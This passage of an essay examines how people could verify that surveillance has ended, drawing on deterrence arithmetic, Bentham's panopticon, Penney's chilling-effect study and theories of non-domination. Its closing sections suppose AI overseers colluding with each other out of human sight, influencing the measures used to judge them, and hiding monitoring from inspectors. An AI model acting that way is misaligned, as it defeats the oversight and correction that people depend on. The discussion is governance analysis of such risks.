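Even published totals can reveal too much. Frankle and colleagues point out that in a district with little crime, learning that a judge has approved some surveillance could alert a criminal gang. They suggest that judges sign as members of a group, so that the public learns that a judge approved an order but not which one. Each such concession protects an investigation but leaves outsiders with slightly less to check, so the officials whose conduct the log records should not decide how much to withhold. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters (2024)*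 tests how well existing public reporting works for one kind of secret demand for records, and expresses the hope that Congress will combine such evidence with the newer cryptographic designs.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an undeclared server that random sampling would miss. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for staff who report concealment and, at the highest level, rewards for people who disclose unaccounted computing power.

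The chance that someone reports a secret monitoring programme depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who knows has an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 20 employees know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰), compared with about 6 per cent if only two know. Automation may therefore weaken this safeguard, because an AI overseer might need only a handful of engineers, whereas a secret police force needs many people to listen to telephone calls.

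The chances are also not independent, because one colleague's resignation may encourage others to speak, or a dismissal may silence everybody. A reward and legal protection can raise the 3 per cent, but they cannot create witnesses to something the overseer does without telling its operator.

### When cheating pays

An audit can deter an operator from secret monitoring even if it would not always detect it. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols (2018)* describes this as the purpose of accountability protocols in computing, which often build trust in a third party by exposing dishonest behaviour. The simplest condition for deterrence is:

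p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the cheating, F is the penalty, and G is the gain. Suppose secret monitoring is worth $10 million to an operator. If every discovery in the camera sample had led to a penalty, the chance of punishment would be 65 per cent, and cheating would lose money on average once the penalty exceeded about $15 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion.

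Legal limits on fines can keep penalties too low to deter monitoring. For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks at most €400 million. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the expected fine is €40 million, and monitoring worth more than that would still be profitable. Even certain detection would not remove the incentive if the penalty were smaller than the gain. If Google had gained the $2.36 billion that the plaintiffs claimed, an estimate the judge found unsupported, it would have kept about $1.9 billion after paying the $425 million verdict.

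The formula leaves out the loss of customers, the cost of being ordered to stop, and the possibility of prison for executives, all of which can deter a company more than a fine. It also assumes that operators weigh costs and benefits, when many of the failures in American cities look more like neglect. Very high penalties can also discourage honest reports. Flock itself told Cambridge about the two cameras its technicians had wrongly installed. A supplier might not report such a mistake if the penalty could ruin it. Regulators can reduce this problem by fining operators much less for violations they report promptly than for those they hide.

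In *AI and Trust*, Schneier argues that people can rely on strangers and companies largely because laws and security technology make them predictable. He wants rules for AI whose violations people can recognise, with penalties large enough to change behaviour. He would apply these rules to the people and companies that control AI systems, because he thinks a human is always responsible for what a system does, at least for now. Fining the operator gives it a reason to check whether its overseer is still collecting data after being told to stop.

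Schneier relies on governments to enforce those rules, but a government may also be the operator. If one of its departments is fined, the money goes back to the same treasury, so the state loses nothing. Independent courts, elections and a free press can still hold officials personally accountable, and the British rulings against MI5 show that a tribunal can rule against its own state's security service. With Bostrom's freedom tags, however, officials could also watch the judges, the journalists and any employee considering talking to either.

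## What not knowing does to people, and answers that do not depend on proof

People who can't find out whether monitoring has ended still have to decide what to say, what to read and where to go. If they assume it continues, they may restrain themselves almost as much as they did when they were watched, even if the operator has switched everything off. In 1787, Jeremy Bentham planned a prison around this kind of uncertainty.

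### An inspector nobody can see

Bentham's *Panopticon* adapts his brother Samuel's building to prisons. The cells form a ring, and the inspector sits in a lodge at the centre. Bentham put blinds on the lodge windows and added partitions inside, because light shining through the lodge could still show whether anyone was in it. He also planned a tin speaking tube from each cell to the lodge, partly so that no prisoner could tell when the inspector was busy with another.

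Bentham wrote that the inspector would ideally watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that is impossible, he thought the next best thing was for each prisoner to have reason to believe he is being watched and no way to confirm that he isn't.

Foucault (1977), in *Discipline & Punish*, describes this power as "visible and unverifiable". The prisoner always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone is looking, so he polices himself. The effects of surveillance can be permanent even when the watching is intermittent. Foucault adds that it doesn't matter who operates the tower, or why. On this reasoning, the prison would work for a while with nobody in the tower, and a street camera that a city has switched off but left in place could affect passers-by in the same way.

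Bentham did not think that belief alone would be enough. He wanted the inspector to watch as much as possible, because prisoners would try small offences, then larger ones, and learn to tell loose inspection from strict. Suppose a prisoner thinks there is an even chance that the tower is occupied, and that an inspector would punish three minor offences in ten. After ten unpunished offences, his estimate of the chance that anyone is there falls to about 3 per cent.

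People can learn this way only if penalties are quick and light enough to risk. A dissident who could go to prison for a single message can't safely send several to test whether she is being monitored. If the overseer stores messages for later, she also can't conclude much from the lack of an immediate reaction. The people with the most to lose may therefore keep acting as if they are watched the longest after a system has really stopped.

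An announcement may not help them much. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that people who hear that nobody is watching them start to doubt that specific claim, which could be false or a test, rather than return to having no belief about the matter. They may become more candid or more guarded depending on how far they trust it. The paper presents this as an argument, not an experimental result.

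### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

A chilling effect occurs when fear of surveillance or punishment deters people from doing something lawful. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney looked for this effect by comparing Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", from a US government list for monitoring social media, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

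Penney fitted this model to the 32 monthly totals:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months after + error

Here Yₜ is the number of views in month t, and "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is any later change in the trend. The model separates a sudden drop from a decline that had already begun.

| Articles | Estimated change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
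|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | −34% | Yes |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | −24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | −26% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies, without two outlying articles | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | No |

The fall across all of Wikipedia could account for more than half of the fall in the terrorism articles. Penney subtracts it and still finds a drop of about 10 per cent. The comparison with articles on security agencies is less clear than the last column suggests, because the difference between a significant fall of 26 per cent and a non-significant fall of 19 per cent may not itself be significant. But when Penney corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, the gap widens, with falls of 25 per cent and 7 per cent.

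The evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding one article, the page on Hamas, which drew many readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. The disclosures made no significant difference to the long-term trend when that page was included, but when it was excluded, a monthly rise of about 41,000 views turned into a monthly fall of about 26,000 after the disclosures. The conflicts are a good reason to exclude the page, but the sudden drop is still much better established than the lasting one.

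Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He reads this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, but the average is below the midpoint of 3.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later used the statistics as evidence in its lawsuit against the NSA, submitting them in the *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). Salzberg, an expert for the other side, called the method "deeply flawed" in the *Salzberg Declaration*. The *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) argued that the comparison articles were unsuitable, that data ending in July 2014 could not show an effect years later, and that nothing tied the drop to the particular programme at issue. Penney rejected the criticism in the *Reply Declaration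 of Jonathon Penney* (2019). The case ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

Other studies that Penney reviews found smaller or shorter effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after June 2013. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that people changed their behaviour at first but the change "faded quickly". In an experiment on the risk of embarrassing disclosures online, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign of a chilling effect and concluded that scholars had overstated the danger. Their participants had partly chosen their own exposure, which may have biased the result.

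In June 2013, people's knowledge of surveillance changed, but the surveillance itself did not. Some readers may even have been reacting to the NSA's bulk email programme, which had ended in 2011. If Penney is right about the cause, people responded to what they believed, as Foucault's account predicts. Preibusch's result suggests that the response can also fade while the surveillance continues. None of these studies followed people after an operator claimed to have stopped monitoring them, so they can't show how long the effects would last after monitoring ended.

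### Observed doctors and warned writers

Research in hospitals suggests that people relax when they can tell that nobody is watching. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of views on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a finding that clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour under observation and 1.48 times otherwise. The two rates should have been similar if the clinicians had assumed that someone was always watching. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of a video camera, but less often than in front of a human observer.

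These figures do not establish a general rule. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies that found no single observer effect. The paper describes an experiment in which one group of writers receives a notice about AI detection and another does not. Both groups know they are in a study, so comparing them separates the effect of the notice from the effect of being observed. The writers don't know what "AI-sounding" text looks like, so the notice gives them a reason to worry but no clear way to respond. People under an AI overseer may be in the same position, since they seldom know what it flags as suspicious.

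Even a harmless change in behaviour has a drawback. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* points out that people under surveillance cannot show that they would have behaved well without it. If a city stops its surveillance but nobody believes it has stopped, residents may keep behaving cautiously, and officials may wrongly take this as proof that people obey the law only because of the cameras.

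### Tony Doyle's perfect voyeur

If the tower is empty, the prisoners' fear is mistaken, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone still wrongs them. On Macnish's access account, an idle camera does not take away anyone's privacy, though he can still object to the fear it causes.

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from freedom instead of privacy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the capacity to interfere with a person arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. The standard example in this tradition of political philosophy, known as republicanism, is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but he is unfree because the master could change his mind. A city that can restart its cameras at will has a similar power over residents, even if it never restarts them.

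One difficulty is that almost everyone has some power to watch others. A neighbour could film the street with her phone, but it would be strange to say that she dominates everyone who lives there. Pettit can reply that the law limits what she may do and that her victims can challenge her. It follows that a city that needs a court's permission to restart its cameras dominates people less than one whose police chief can restart them alone, even though the cameras are identical.

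Tony Doyle's *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) considers the opposite case, in which someone watches or listens in secret and nobody ever discovers or publicises it. Doyle argues that this perfect voyeurism is not wrong, and that three philosophers' attempts to show otherwise all fail. He accepts that voyeurism can do grave harm if someone detects or publicises it, and to that extent he wants it severely punished. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) is more critical of voyeurism, listing several troubling features, including deceit and the violation of social norms, and calling it "something of a moral misdemeanor".

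An overseer that stores everything and never uses it resembles the perfect voyeur. An overseer that has stopped monitoring but can't prove it is the reverse, because people suffer even though nobody is watching. A third concern described in the encyclopedia helps separate the two cases. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon held that people have an interest in not having to be constantly alert to observation.

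| What someone objects to | Perfect voyeur | Overseer off, but able to restart | Overseer dismantled, but nobody believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains access to her life | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody has unchecked power over her | Yes, if he could use what he learns | Yes | No |
| She has to stay alert | No, because she suspects nothing | Yes | Yes |

Each objection calls for different evidence. Someone who objects to access needs to know that nobody is watching, while someone who objects to power needs to know who could restart the system and who could prevent that. Convincing people is essential only for the third objection, because even a real shutdown doesn't help someone who still feels she has to be careful.

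Doyle's argument is hard to turn into a policy, even if he is right about a single undetected act. Nobody can know in advance that a secret will last, and the NSA's secret surveillance was exposed in 2013. If a state openly adopted the principle that undetected watching is harmless, everyone would have reason to suspect they were being watched, and the watching would cause the anxiety that the perfect voyeur avoids causing.

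### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a science fiction writer, proposed reciprocal transparency in his book *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, so he wanted citizens to have access to them too, including cameras that watch the police. People could then catch officials who abused their power, even if they could not stop officials from watching.

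Bentham similarly wanted prisons open to any curious visitor, who would help the inspector if he did his duty and bear witness against him if he didn't. A visitor could also have seen whether the inspector's lodge was empty. The prisoners couldn't see this themselves, but they might have believed a stranger more readily than they would the inspector.

The best objection to Brin is that equal information does not give people equal power. If an officer and a resident watch each other, only the officer can arrest the other. Mutual access would help the resident only if a court, a newspaper or the voters acted on what she saw. It would also give a violent former partner the same view of her street as the police. Watching an AI overseer is harder still, because a public camera in its data centre would show the servers but not what they were computing.

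### Limits on use

Another approach is to let the information exist but restrict how anyone may use it. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner distinguishes a pure interest in concealing personal information from an instrumental interest, which comes from fear that someone will use the information against the person it describes. Most people feel embarrassed if a stranger sees them naked, even if it has no further consequences. A driver who worries about her location records, by contrast, may mainly fear what her employer or the police would do with them.

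Limits on use address the second kind of fear. A law could bar insurers from setting premiums with camera data, or courts from admitting it except in trials for serious violence. If a resident puts the chance of continued monitoring at 30 per cent, a rule that cuts the possible harm to a tenth reduces her expected loss as much as evidence that cuts the chance to 3 per cent. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of exposing continued monitoring, she would need 52 tests that found nothing to reach 3 per cent, and the overseer would have to be unable to recognise the tests.

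However, people can hide how they use information just as they can hide that they recorded it. An employer who dismisses someone because of a private message can give lateness as the reason. The NSA's automated checks of telephone records broke the court's limits for years before the judges found out. Limits on use are most convincing where the decision is public and someone has to give reasons for it, as in a criminal trial. They do little for a person who simply doesn't want to be seen.

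### Dividing the power among rivals

A society could also require several bodies to cooperate before any of them can observe people. The police might control the cameras, while a court holds the decryption keys and an opposition party or civil liberties group can veto each search. Bostrom's structured transparency follows this approach. Residents need not trust any of these bodies fully, as long as they believe the bodies distrust one another. A party that expects to lose the next election has a good reason to refuse its rivals a tool they could later use against it.

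Requiring several rivals to approve a search gives much stronger protection if they decide independently. If each of three would wrongly approve a search one time in ten, all three would do so one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance of an emergency in which they all say yes, the chance of wrongful approval rises to about 5 per cent, and adding more rivals would barely reduce it. Fear of terrorism can unite parties that agree on little else. Rivals may also prefer a deal in which each approves the others' searches.

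The same method might work with several AI systems that watch each other. Rost suggests that superintelligent systems with different objectives could change the analysis of domination and resilience, but leaves that question for separate work. Systems built on the same model might share blind spots or cooperate easily. People would have difficulty telling rivalry from collusion if they could not follow the systems' communication with each other.

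### Conditions for an AI authority

If people cannot verify what a highly capable AI is doing, they might still ask whether it holds its power on acceptable terms. Rost considers an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited domain such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and they have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, and judges the arrangement by six conditions:

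| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? |
| Accountability | Can someone demand an explanation and impose a penalty? |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down with the abilities they have? |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and constrain what it does? |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where more local institutions cannot? |
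| Resilience | Would the rest of government still work without it? |

A periodic renewal requirement would make monitoring lapse unless people chose to continue it, whereas Flock's maintenance system appears to have restarted cameras unless somebody intervened. The resilience condition matters too, because a society that could not function without its overseer would find it hard to switch the overseer off, even if the law allowed it.

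Rost concludes that the arrangement fails structurally on four of the six conditions. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the AI's scope and making government more resilient. The other two, on legitimacy and non-domination, require new theory. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they could not follow even with full access. Citizens cannot judge the second kind. They could judge the AI by its results, but it might be able to influence the measures they used.

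The safeguards also tend to fail together when an AI is far more capable than everyone who oversees it. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and replace her at the end of her term. One safeguard can make up for a weakness in another because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. People lose this ability with such an AI, so transparency, explanation and sanctions all weaken at once.

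The main objection to relying on such conditions is that they still require verification. A law can require the overseer to stop on 1 March unless parliament renews its mandate, but people still need evidence on 2 March that it has stopped. Rost's pessimism applies less to that question than to whether the AI governs well. An inspector can see that a camera has no power supply without following a superintelligent system's reasoning. But she needs to know where all the cameras are, and an overseer that can outthink her could make them very hard to find.
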